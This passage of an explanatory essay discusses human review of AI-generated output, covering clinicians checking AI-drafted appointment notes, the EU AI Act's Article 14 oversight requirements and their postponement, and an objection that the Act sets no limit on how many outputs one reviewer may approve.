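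These notes have one advantage over most AI-written text because the clinician was present at the appointment. A clinician who reviews the draft soon afterwards can compare much of it with their memory, and may notice an omission without searching a long record. The number of notes also depends on the number of appointments rather than the model's writing speed. But longer drafts still increase the reading time for each appointment.

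### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, guard against relying on it too much, and override or ignore its output. The article generally doesn't require them to check every item.

It makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Before anyone acts on an identification, at least two competent people must separately verify it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

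These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including AI that helps courts research and interpret the law, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A law firm's drafting tool would not normally count as high-risk, so the strictest duty to check its citations comes from the courts, not the Act.

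Naito objects that Article 14 assumes reviewers have enough time to examine everything they approve, no matter how much there is. Article 14 sets no limit on how many outputs one person may oversee. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day is overseeing the system effectively.
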